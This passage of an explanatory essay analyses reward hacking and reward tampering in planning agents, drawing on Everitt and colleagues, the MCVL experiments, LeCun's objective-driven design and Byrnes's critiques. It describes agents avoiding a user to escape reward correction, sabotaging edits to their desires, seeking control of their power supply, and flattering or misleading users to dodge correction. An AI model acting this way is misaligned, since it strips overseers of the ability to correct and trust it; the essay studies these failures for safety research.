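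It doesn't help to consider only near-optimal policies, or only policies that choose nearly the same action every time, because these sets also include small variations of their policies. A finite list of policies can avoid the problem, but the paper gives no general condition that guarantees an imperfect model will be safe on such a list.

The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. It proves that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but the difference in return may be tiny, and training may never encounter the pair. The proof also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

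### Wrong model or wrong reward?

Joar Skalse and colleagues had earlier defined reward hacking in a similar way, as a case where two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how to turn any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking.

The method uses discounted visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. It takes the real-environment counts for π′, the policy that wrongly scores higher under the model, and subtracts those for π, the better policy. The difference is a new reward function, R′.

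Suppose the original reward is 1 for each visit to state a and 0 for each visit to state b, and each state has only one available action. Policy π visits a 3 times and b once, while π′ visits a once and b 3 times. The original reward correctly ranks π higher, by 3 to 1. R′ gives −2 for each visit to a and +2 for each visit to b, so π earns −4 and π′ earns +4. R′ therefore ranks π′ higher in the real environment, just as the faulty world model did under the original reward.

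An agent with the right reward but a wrong world model makes the same choice between these two policies as an agent with an accurate world model and the wrong reward, R′. Someone who saw only the choice could not tell whether to repair the reward or the world model. The construction guarantees the same choice only for this pair of policies, and R′ might not resemble any goal a person would write.

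The reverse conversion is not always possible. Suppose one reward function gives 1 whenever the agent takes action 1, and another gives 1 whenever it takes action 2. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, always taking action 1 returns 10 under the first function and 0 under the second, and these returns are reversed for always taking action 2. This is reward hacking, but neither reward depends on the state, so no error in predicting states could change either policy's return. A badly written reward function can therefore cause failures that a perfect world model would not prevent.

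### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a guarantee for agents that plan over a short enough horizon. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and uses two quantities. The first, δ, is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, across all states and actions. The second, ε, is the size of ranking error that the builder will tolerate. A pair of policies counts as a failure only if π is really better by more than ε and the model favours π′ by more than ε. No pair fails if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no greater than

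H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If ε is 1 and δ is 0.01, then H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11. The guarantee therefore requires γ to be at most about 0.909, even though the model never misplaces more than 1% of the probability.

DreamerV3 and the Atari version of MuZero use a γ of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333. Keeping ε at 1 over that horizon would require a δ of about 0.000009 or less. If δ stayed at 0.01, the guarantee would rule out only ranking errors larger than about 256, when the highest possible return is 333.

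These figures describe the worst case. In two small examples with γ at 0.9, the largest ranking errors were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula gave limits of 8.79 and 8.52. The theorem also does not cover agents like MuZero and Dreamer, which predict only a limited number of steps before relying on a value function.

These results hold equally when the reward function is exact, because the definition of exploitation uses the same reward function for both transition models. PETS passes all four tests but, like agent A in the corridor, can still choose a bad plan if its networks predict a good state that would not occur.

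### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is fresh data, but it corrects missed rewards more slowly than false rewards or false states, as in the corridor. On a robot, each correction may also require a real failure. Dreamer 4 can't collect fresh data during training, so it depends on precautions such as keeping specially selected successes out of its video-prediction loss.

Shorter rollouts give errors less time to build up. If each imagined step has a 2% chance of departing permanently from what would really happen, about 10% of rollouts will have gone wrong after 5 steps, 26% after 15 and 64% after 50. But with short rollouts, the agent either depends more on its value function, which is also learned, or, like PETS, ignores rewards that come after the rollout ends.

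Ensembles, like the five networks in PETS, can reveal where a model lacks data. Suppose five networks predict returns of 9, 4, 3, 2 and 2 for an unfamiliar plan, and all five predict 3.5 for a familiar one. The averages are 4 and 3.5, so the unfamiliar plan looks better. If the builder subtracts the standard deviation as a penalty for disagreement, the unfamiliar plan's score drops to about 1.4 and the agent chooses the familiar one. MOReL, an agent that learns from fixed recordings, is stricter and treats highly uncertain steps as leading to a state it can't leave.

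Networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same wrong prediction. In the corridor, where the lamp stood at the goal in every training run, all five might learn to count cells from the lamp. Penalizing uncertainty discourages exploration, which is why some other agents seek out uncertain states.

DreamerV3 trains its reward predictor on encoded observations but uses it on predicted states. A builder can avoid this mismatch by training the predictor on predicted states paired with recorded rewards, as MuZero does. The predictor can then compensate for consistent errors in the world model. If the model always places the cup 2 centimetres too far left, the predictor can learn to predict reward for the shifted position. This is an advantage of learned reward over a hand-written reward function, which can't adapt to the model's errors.

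The same training can create false rewards when the world model's errors are less regular. If the recorded actions put the cup on the shelf but the model predicts that it falls, the training example pairs a fallen cup with a reward of 1. Enough examples like this could teach the predictor to predict reward for dropping the cup. The training also covers only actions the agent has already taken. Even in MuZero, He and colleagues found the largest errors on the action sequences the agent was least likely to choose.

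## Does it matter for reward tampering where the reward is computed?

In reward tampering, the agent corrupts the reward signal itself, unlike in the faults described in the previous section. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines which agents have an incentive to do this. That depends partly on whether the agent plans with a reward function or with a prediction of the reward signal, which is the distinction the decision test covers.

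Everitt and colleagues separate two kinds of tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the program that computes the reward, the feedback that trains that program, or the program's output. For example, a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, so a capable agent could in principle set its own score. An agent tampers with the function's input if it leaves the program alone but feeds it false information. A self-driving car would do this if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

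Exploiting a badly written rule is neither kind. The chess program that captures pieces and loses games has not interfered with anything.

### What the causal diagrams show

Everitt and colleagues analyse incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and connect the agent's decisions, the rewards it maximizes, and everything else. However capable the agent becomes, it can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. Such a path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one. For instance, the agent gains nothing by changing a reward function that already gives the maximum everywhere.

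An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent's actions can affect its reward by changing the next state, as the builder intends, or by changing the reward function itself. The agent's objective doesn't favor the first route over the second.

Their main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds. The reward at each step is

R = θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area)

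The reward program starts with the wrong weights and rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the weights to θ_d = 1 for diamonds and θ_r = −1 for rocks. Two other squares let the agent flip the weights itself. An ordinary agent's best policy is to set both to 1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would receive 3 per step, while the intended reward would be 1 − 2 = −1.

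### Scoring plans with today's function

One solution goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent predicts the states a plan would lead to and scores them all with the reward function it has now, even if the plan would change that function later. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, with RF short for reward function. At time k, the agent maximizes

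Σₜ R(Sₜ; θₖ) instead of Σₜ R(Sₜ; θₜ)

The two sums differ only in the subscript on θ. The second sum scores a plan that flips the number for rocks at the new rate for every rock, but the first uses the old rate throughout, so the flip doesn't raise the plan's score.

This calculation needs predicted states and a reward function that the agent can apply to them. In Everitt and colleagues' pseudocode, the standard agent's model predicts rewards, and the agent picks the policy with the highest predicted total. The current-RF agent's model predicts states, and the agent runs the reward function on each one. An agent without a world model has no predicted states to score. MuZero has predicted states, but it scores them with its trained reward output instead of such a function.

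A change to the function also affects what the agent does afterwards, and Everitt and colleagues describe two ways of handling this:

- One agent takes the effect into account. It predicts that a corrected function would make it stop collecting rocks, which scores badly under today's function. It therefore avoids the user and gathers rocks.
- The other plans as if today's function would govern all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or to flip the numbers. It passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

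PETS appears to be the second kind, since it scores each whole plan with its current reward function and replans after every action. This makes the function easy to correct, but also means PETS would do nothing to protect it from an accident.

The result for the second kind of agent assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the world and that it scores states without regard to later versions of itself. The first assumption fails if other agents can read the function, because an agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. The result for the first kind of agent also assumes that changes to the function carry no information about what will happen next. Even if all the assumptions hold, the function can be a bad one, and the agent may gain by falsifying the function's input.

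Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the user's feedback as evidence about the reward the user intends. Such an agent gains nothing by faking the feedback, as long as it knows how reliable each source is. But it still has an incentive to make the feedback more informative, which it could do by forcefully interrogating the user.

### From the delusion box to model-based utility

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau illustrated the problem of false input with a thought experiment called the delusion box. The box sits between the agent and the world, and the agent can use it to alter what it observes, including its reward. Hibbard (2013) recounts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that Ring and Orseau showed reinforcement-learning agents will choose to do so. He compares this to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current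 into the reward centre of their brains.

In 2012, Hibbard proposed a remedy he called model-based utility functions. The agent learns a model of its environment, and the utility function scores the state of the environment inferred from that model. Observations matter only as evidence about that state. If the agent puts a picture in front of its camera, a good model predicts that the camera will show the picture and that the room will stay the same, so the score doesn't rise.

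According to Everitt and colleagues, Hibbard showed this only for specific cases. They give conditions under which such an agent has no incentive to tamper with its predictive model. They add that the remedy works only if the reward function can determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done. They cite MuZero's network as an example of where such beliefs might be stored. But MuZero's latent states have no agreed meaning, so the remedy would need a decoder or another trained network in MuZero.

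Further training can also change how a model encodes its beliefs. One version might represent 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has a weaker incentive to falsify the image, because doing so would also corrupt its own observations. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can falsify that image without losing its own view. In this respect, moving the reward process further from the agent could make tampering more attractive.

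### One robot, three designs

Suppose a robot has ten steps in which to put a cup on a shelf. A program uses a camera to check the shelf and gives a reward of 1 on every step when it detects a cup. Fetching the cup takes four steps, so the intended plan returns 6. The robot could instead spend one step reaching a switch that fixes the program's output at 1, for a return of 9. Or it could spend two steps placing a photograph of a cup in front of the camera, for a return of 8.

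The table shows the return each agent would predict for the two dishonest plans, before and after trying them and training on the results. All of the agents predict 6 for the honest plan. PETS has two rows because its predictions depend on what its world model tracks.

| What scores the plan | Switch, before | Switch, after | Photograph, before | Photograph, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the reward signal, as in MuZero | Probably 0 | 9 | 0 to 8 | 8 |
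| Fixed function, as in PETS, if the model tracks the cup itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed function, as in PETS, if the model tracks only what the camera detects | 0 | 0 | Probably 0 | 8 |
| Predictor trained on fixed labels, as in Dreamer 4 | Probably 0 | No change | 0 to 8 | No change |

The first agent has never recorded a reward without a cup on the shelf, so it most likely predicts no reward for hitting the switch and fetches the cup. If it then hits the switch while exploring, it receives rewards it had not predicted. Training raises its prediction for the switch, and hitting the switch becomes the plan with the highest predicted reward. The photograph could mislead the agent sooner, because a predictor that works from images may predict the same reward for a picture of a cup as for a real one.

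An agent like PETS never gains anything from the switch, because its plan's score doesn't include the program's output. The photograph can still create an incentive to tamper. In a simulator, the cup's position comes directly from the physics, but a real robot has to infer it from sensors. If the robot's model learns only to predict the sensor reading, it will correctly predict that the photograph produces a "cup" reading, and the written function will then return 1. So a fixed function removes the incentive to tamper with the program but not necessarily the incentive to tamper with its input.

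A learned value function could restore the incentive to turn the switch on. If a planner uses the written function for three steps and then a value function trained on the received signal, the value function will assign high value to states with the switch on. A builder could prevent this by recomputing the rewards in stored experience with the written function before training the value function.

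The last agent receives no reward signal after its builders have labelled the recordings, so it learns nothing from flipping the switch. Its policy can still exploit errors in the reward predictor, which is model exploitation rather than tampering. The protection ends if the builders add new recordings and label them using a signal that the robot has corrupted.

All of this is inference from how the designs work. Everitt and colleagues derive incentives from diagrams and reason about what optimal agents would do, without training any. They also assume an agent that learns while it acts, and only expect their results to carry over in some form to agents trained on fixed data, such as Dreamer 4.

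### A test with trained agents

Experiments by Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, cover part of the table. They wanted an agent that could keep learning without learning to tamper. Their method, MCVL, decides whether an agent should learn from each new experience by asking whether the result would look good to the agent as it is now:

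1. The agent compares the reward it has just received with its reward predictor's estimate. If the two are close, it stores the experience and carries on.
2. Otherwise, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It runs both resulting policies and scores them with the agent's current reward predictor and value function, which it holds fixed during scoring.
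4. If the copy with the new experience scores at least as well, the agent stores the experience. If not, the program discards it and resets the environment.

In the cup example, the copy that trains on the switch learns to press it. The current predictor scores that copy's policy at about 0 and the other copy's at 6, so the program discards the experience.

Opryshko and colleagues applied MCVL to DDQN and TD3, two standard agents that have no world model and don't plan. They used seven tasks, each with a way to raise the reward signal without doing what the designer intended. They also tested a simpler defence, which freezes the reward predictor after early training and then trains the agent on the predictor's output with no further checks. The last column compares this defence with an agent trained on the true reward.

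| Task | What raises the signal | Frozen predictor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Pressing a cell that pays 5, which involves moving the box the wrong way | Matches |
| Absent Supervisor | Taking a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is present | Far worse |
| Tomato Watering | Using a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato | Worse |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Flipping a switch that makes rocks pay 10 instead of −1 | Matches |
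| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps, which pays 50 | Matches |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Running with hard impacts that set off a faulty sensor | Matches |
| HalfCheetah | Running fast with the front close to the ground, which sets off a faulty sensor | Matches |

The ordinary agents learned to exploit the false rewards. In Reacher, TD3 consistently did so once the arm's target happened to fall inside the special region, which supports the "before" and "after" columns for agents that learn from the signal. Agents using MCVL performed about as well as the agent trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, over ten runs each.

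The frozen predictor is the closest test of the Dreamer 4 row, although here the policy kept learning in the real environment. It did well in five tasks, which suggests that fixing the objective before the agent discovers any tampering often suffices. But in Absent Supervisor, the early data always included a supervisor, and the frozen predictor went wrong once the supervisor was sometimes missing. Nine of its ten runs ended below the worst run of the agent trained on the true reward. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen predictor until the predicted return was far above anything achievable and true performance collapsed.

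Tomato Watering is the environment closest to the photograph example. MCVL succeeded there only because the researchers gave it a model that tracked the real tomatoes instead of their appearance. The frozen-predictor agent had no such model, so Opryshko and colleagues don't consider it fair to compare the two agents there.

### What MCVL depends on

MCVL needs early data that contain no tampering. For the four grid tasks, the researchers collected these data in versions with the exploit removed. For the three simulated robots, random movement was enough because it rarely triggered the false rewards. With no early training, MCVL did no better than the ordinary agent. In Box Moving, 300 steps of early training were enough for every run to succeed.

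The guarantee is also only as good as the agent's own estimates. If the scoring error is at most ε, MCVL is certain to reject an experience only when learning from it would lower the true return by more than 2ε. With exact dynamics and enough test runs, ε is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q

Here n is the number of steps in each test run, ε_R is the largest error in predicted reward and ε_Q is the largest error in the value function. Most of the grid tasks used γ = 0.95 and n = 30. With ε_R = 0.05 and ε_Q = 1, the limit is about 15.7 × 0.05 + 0.215 × 1 = 1.0, so only losses above about 2 are certain to be caught. Opryshko and colleagues think the real margin is smaller because the same errors affect both copies and partly cancel.

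Detection became less reliable when the real task looked different from the early data. Increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten, a purely visual change, caused mistakes. MCVL also can't correct a bad objective that the predictor has already learned, such as a racing game's reward for collecting boosts when the designer wanted the boat to finish the course. On the three robot tasks, training with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

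Almost all the scoring used the environment's true dynamics. A learned model worked just as well in Box Moving, but Opryshko and colleagues did not try one in the harder tasks. The experiments therefore did not test the two PETS rows or MuZero's planning.

### Do planning agents pursue the reward signal?

Steven Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that a planning agent is generally not trying to maximize its reward signal. He means agents, such as MuZero, that can't query the true reward function and must learn about it from experience. Such an agent chooses plans by its learned reward and value estimates, which Byrnes calls its desires. The reward signal comes from outside the agent and changes those desires afterward.

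An agent could therefore know all about its reward signal without valuing it. Byrnes's example is a child who learns that eating candy is rewarding and later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. The child already expects the reward from candy, so there is no prediction error to make the brain signals attractive in themselves. Similarly, a robot that already predicts reward from cups has no reason to value the switch just because it has learned what the switch does. The robot might even avoid the switch, since pressing it would lead to a future with fewer cups.

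This protection depends on the robot not trying the switch. The first press produces a reward with no cup in sight, and training responds to this large prediction error by raising the estimate for whatever the agent credits for the reward. Byrnes accepts that an agent can come to value reward itself, but he expects this to be one desire among several. He thinks that an agent aware of the editing process will by default try to sabotage it to protect its current desires. The agent that avoids the user to keep collecting rocks has the same incentive.

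A comment below his post replies that the usual analysis can still apply to planning agents built specifically to maximize future reward. Another comment, on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, gives as examples tree search and AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It describes AlphaGo-style agents as combining a search that directly maximizes reward with learned estimates that guide the search.

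The reply is most persuasive for AlphaZero. Suppose its value output overrates capturing pieces. A deeper search will find lines where the captures lose the game, and training on the results of real games will correct the value output. On this view, the learned estimates are only a shortcut, and with enough search and training the agent pursues the result of the game.

This argument fits MuZero less well, because searching deeper only adds more predicted rewards. MuZero has to correct its predictions from experience, and an agent in a large world with irreversible actions can't try everything. More search also brings an agent with a written rule closer to the rewards the rule assigns to predicted states, where the switch is worth 0, whereas more training brings a reward predictor closer to the signal, where the switch is worth 9. So if the reply is right that learned estimates eventually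 catch up with reward, the case for worrying about tampering in agents like MuZero is stronger.

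## What does the record suggest for larger objective-driven agents?

Yann LeCun wants to build far more capable agents around a fixed objective. In his design, a trained world model predicts what each plan would lead to, and an untrained module, the intrinsic cost, scores how undesirable the predicted states are. Nobody appears to have built the full design, but smaller agents have already run into several of the problems it would face.

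### Six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent with six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor signals.
- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts the states that would follow from proposed actions.
- The cost module scores those states.
- Short-term memory stores states together with their costs.
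- The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

The cost module has a fixed part and a trained part. For a state s, it computes

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Each IC is one term of the intrinsic cost, such as pain or hunger, and each TC is one term of a trainable critic. The configurator sets the weights u and v.

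To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, carries out the first action or first few, and starts again. PETS does much the same with randomly sampled plans, whereas LeCun prefers to follow the gradient of the cost back through the world model to the actions. Planning this way is slow, so the agent also trains a policy to copy the planned actions. LeCun calls planning Mode 2 and acting directly from the policy Mode 1.

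The critic estimates costs that lie beyond the planned steps. When the intrinsic cost scores a state, the memory stores the time, the state and the score. In the simplest form of training, the critic takes a stored state from time τ and learns to predict the intrinsic cost δ steps later by minimizing

‖IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖²

Some of the stored states are imagined, so errors in the world model can also enter the critic's training.

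LeCun presents this design as an alternative to external rewards, which can confuse readers who think of the intrinsic cost as external. He points out that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can discover its reward function only by acting and seeing what reward it receives. His agent contains the function and can apply it to any state it predicts. The intrinsic cost is therefore inside the agent, but it is not one of the parts the agent learns.

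### Guardrails

In later talks, LeCun gives safety its own terms in the objective. In the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) separated a task objective, which measures how far a predicted state is from the goal, from guardrail objectives, which are immutable and "ensure safety". The task objective scores the last state of a plan, and the guardrails score every state along the way. An agent that plans at several levels of detail has guardrails at each level. LeCun wants such systems to be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

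An earlier form of the idea appears in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, which listed violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things the intrinsic cost would measure.

In the Harvard lecture, LeCun contrasted his design with language models, which he called uncontrollable. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, and no later token can correct it, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, or about 37% when e is 1% and n is 100. But the same arithmetic applies to a world model that feeds each prediction into the next, and the guardrails score those predictions. Replanning after every action helps because the agent keeps returning to real observations. It helps less when an early action commits the agent to a harm that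 only an accurate long-range prediction would have revealed.

A guardrail that is one term in a sum can also be outweighed by the other terms. Suppose a robot has to deliver a tray. The route through a crowded corridor has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 3, and the route around it has a task cost of 5 and a guardrail cost of 0. If the guardrail has a weight of 2, the corridor's total cost is 1 + 6 = 7, so the robot takes the route around it, which has a total of 5. If the configurator lowers the weight to 1, the corridor's total falls to 4 and the robot goes through the crowd, even though the guardrail function hasn't changed.

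LeCun recognizes part of this danger. He warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's drives, including its guardrails, hard to control, and suggests that the configurator should change only the weights of the cost terms. In the example, however, changing one weight was enough for the task to outweigh safety. A builder could instead fix the guardrail weights, or reject every plan whose guardrail cost exceeds a limit. Either would prevent this, but the agent would still depend on its predictions to detect when a plan crosses the limit.

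### What AMI Labs has shown so far

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. The Paris company raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). In its launch statement, included in Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), the company repeats the promise of systems that are "controllable and safe". LeCun himself is sometimes more cautious. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, quotes him as expecting the systems to be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models. He also said the company had prototypes with some common sense.

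The public evidence is thin. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* observed that AMI Labs had neither a product nor a research result in its own name when it raised the money. LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA in December 2025, but that model is for understanding images and text, and the work didn't test an intrinsic cost. AMI's Michael Rabbat said in September 2026 that the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

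The working systems closest to LeCun's design are goal-image planners such as DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, and he co-authored both papers. These planners have a task objective but no guardrails, critic or configurator. So the parts of the design that his safety claim depends on have the least experimental support.

### The design on the four tests

| Test | LeCun's design as written |
|---|---|
| Source | Partly: the function is fixed, but trained modules produce the states it reads |
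| Decision | Pass for the planned steps, with a trained critic beyond them; fail when the policy acts alone |
| Weights | Mostly pass, but the cost may also train perception and the world model |
| Replacement | Partly: the configurator can change weights, but a new fixed term means retraining the critic and policies |

On the source test, the design resembles the goal-image planners more than PETS, because the intrinsic cost is computed from an abstract state that perception has learned to produce. Two features could leave that state without information a guardrail needs. The configurator directs perception towards information relevant to the current task, so a robot set up to find a screwdriver may not represent the person behind it. The world model also leaves out what it can't predict. Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026) reproduces the company's description of models that ignore "unpredictable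 details". It is sensible to ignore the leaves on a tree, but a child near a road can also be unpredictable, and ignoring the child would be risky.

The decision test has a limitation in Mode 1, because the policy chooses an action without using the world model or the cost. The intrinsic cost scores the resulting state only after the robot has moved. A trained policy may have learned to follow the guardrails from the plans it copied, but nothing enforces them in situations those plans didn't cover.

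In Mode 2, the critic estimates distant costs, and LeCun also wants it to provide trained costs that the configurator can use for subgoals. He suggests training a transformer to judge conditions such as whether a nut is on its screw. A trained model would then determine much of what the agent pursues from minute to minute. At one point he writes that his planning procedure differs from classical control in that the cost function is learned, which is true of the total cost but not of its intrinsic part.

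LeCun's design does better on the weights test, because he expects nearly all of the world model's parameters to be learned from predicting observations and gives reward a minor role. But every module is differentiable, and he would let the cost's gradient pass back through the world model and perception for "planning, reasoning, and learning". Planning with that gradient is harmless here because it changes only the proposed actions, but learning could be harmful if it changed perception's weights to lower the cost.

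Suppose the intrinsic cost of a low battery is (1 − b)², where b is perception's estimate of the charge. If the true charge is 0.2 and perception estimates it correctly, the cost is 0.64. The gradient is −1.6, so a training step of size 0.1 applied to the estimate would raise it to 0.36 and lower the cost to 0.41 without charging the battery. Dreamer avoids the equivalent error by holding the world model fixed while the actor learns. LeCun's agent could do the same, but his paper doesn't specify which weights the cost may change.

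LeCun says that the intrinsic cost must be closed to both learning and "external modifications". This removes one motive for reward tampering, because an agent has no reason to prevent edits that it can't expect anyone to make. It also leaves a badly written function in place, though a builder would presumably correct it between versions and retrain the critic and the policies.

### What should the intrinsic cost contain?

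Steven Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how powerful agents will work, and he thinks LeCun's design could in principle lead to kind and controllable ones. But Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody knows what code to put in the design's cost module, and that the costs LeCun suggests would push the agent in the wrong direction.

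He starts with hunger, pain and curiosity. If the agent is penalized for low battery charge and people might refuse to recharge it, it has a reason to gain control of its own power supply, by persuasion or otherwise. Pain and curiosity have similar effects. Removing these terms wouldn't prevent this, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and because almost any goal, even designing a better solar cell, is easier to reach with more power and no interruptions. Treating the agent well wouldn't be enough either, because a person who lacks any concern for others also feels hunger and pain, and may return kindness only while it is useful.

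LeCun's list also includes social terms, such as low cost when nearby people are happy and high cost when they are in pain. He doesn't explain how to compute them, so Byrnes reconstructs a method. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame on questions such as whether someone is praising the robot or in pain. The builders train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze the network and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

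This module would be immutable, but it would still be a trained judge, like the one in World-Env. Byrnes expects it to give an excellent score to a room of people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, who seem happy, feel no pain and keep thanking the robot. The agent might also find that odd textures in a video of smiling people raise the score further. The critic also makes errors when it estimates the cost of plans unlike anything the agent has tried. The agent's search for low cost leads it towards both kinds of error, as in other cases of model exploitation.

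Penalizing unfamiliar plans could limit this. Byrnes sees some promise in the idea but expects the obvious versions to stop the agent from learning new things or doing research, which is what people would want it for.

LeCun does not appear to have answered the post directly. His public view is that the danger is exaggerated, as the headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, indicates. At an event in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that AI will improve gradually across many fields and that, with proper safety standards, developing it is safer than building jets. Gradual progress would give builders time to find and fix bad cost functions, but they would still have to work out what a good one contains. He also said in Seoul that fine-tuning can stop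 language models from giving dangerous answers, a more favourable view of fine-tuning than he gave in his Harvard lecture.

Byrnes does see an advantage in the architecture. Builders would know which part of the agent is the world model, which is the critic, and how each learns, and could use that knowledge to control the agent. One commenter on his post doubts that the labels can be trusted, because values and plans may leak into the world model unless someone prevents it. The stopped-gradient experiments support both views, since builders can block part of this leak, but only if they choose to.

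### A fixed module and a changing representation

Another commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost would read latent states, not camera images. Byrnes replied by asking how an immutable module could keep reading latent states that change as the agent learns. Hibbard's model-based utility functions face the same difficulty.

In LeCun's design, such a change could disable a guardrail without anyone noticing. Suppose the guardrail reads the distance to the nearest person from one latent number, and after more training that number encodes the remaining battery life instead. The predictor learns the new encoding too, so the builder won't see the prediction loss rise.

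Freezing the encoder is the simplest answer, and DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC already do it. The predictor can keep learning because the encoding of its targets doesn't change. But the agent can't learn to represent anything new. If the frozen encoder encodes a person in a reflective suit as part of the machinery, more experience won't correct the mistake.

The cost could instead be computed from raw sensor readings, whose meaning doesn't depend on training. A force gauge, for example, still measures newtons after the agent's networks are updated. To plan, the agent would also need a trained output that predicts the gauge's future readings, but the builder could check that output against each real reading. This works only for quantities that an instrument measures, and a false input can still produce a misleading reading.

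Builders could also let the representation change and retrain the interface. They might keep 10,000 recorded scenes with measured distances to the nearest person, encode them again after each update, and fit a new decoder that turns latent states back into metres, so that the written guardrail receives the same units as before. They could reject any update after which the guardrail misses too many known violations. But the decoder is one more network the planner could exploit, and the recordings can't test it on situations they don't include.

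One commenter replying to Byrnes took "immutable" to mean that people change the intrinsic cost slowly and carefully between versions. The commenter thought the upper levels of the world model should change just as slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years. That would give people time to check each new representation, but it would lose much of the benefit of an agent that learns as it works, and a competitor with a faster-learning agent might not wait. The same commenter suggested training separate networks to translate latent states into readable text, which would make checking easier but again relies on a trained interface.

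### Silver and Sutton's measured rewards

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, proposed a different approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. Rewards would come from measured consequences, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, instead of a person's judgment of an action before the agent takes it.

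No single measurement suits every task, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that selects and combines measurements to fit the user's goal. If the user wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback then trains the network to choose better.

Suppose the network uses the reward

r = w × steps/10,000 + (1 − w) × hours of sleep/8

With w at 0.8, a day of 12,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep earns about 1.09, and a day of 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep earns 0.84. The agent will urge the user to walk more and sleep less. If the user complains of exhaustion and the network lowers w to 0.3, the same pedometer and sleep tracker readings earn 0.80 and 0.94, and the agent reverses its advice.

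The proposal therefore only partly passes the source test. Instruments produce the numbers, but a trained network weights them, much as LeCun's configurator weights his fixed costs. Silver and Sutton also suggest that agents could plan with a world model that predicts reward. Such agents would fail the decision test, as MuZero does. The advantage of the proposal is that the reward is easy to correct. Silver and Sutton argue that if an agent began turning the planet into paperclips, people would show concern early on and the reward would change in response.

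Byrnes responded in April 2025 with *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. As with LeCun's proposal, he agrees that agents of this kind may become powerful but denies that the proposed reward would make them safe. Correction works only if the feedback is honest and the agent allows itself to be corrected. An agent that understands the arrangement could gain by flattering or misleading the user, or by hiding whatever would cause concern. Everitt and colleagues' rock-collecting agent showed the same problem on a small scale when it avoided the user to keep its reward function. LeCun's agent has less reason to resist correction because its intrinsic cost is fixed, but this also prevents it from learning from the user's complaint.

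### Language-model agents and outside graders

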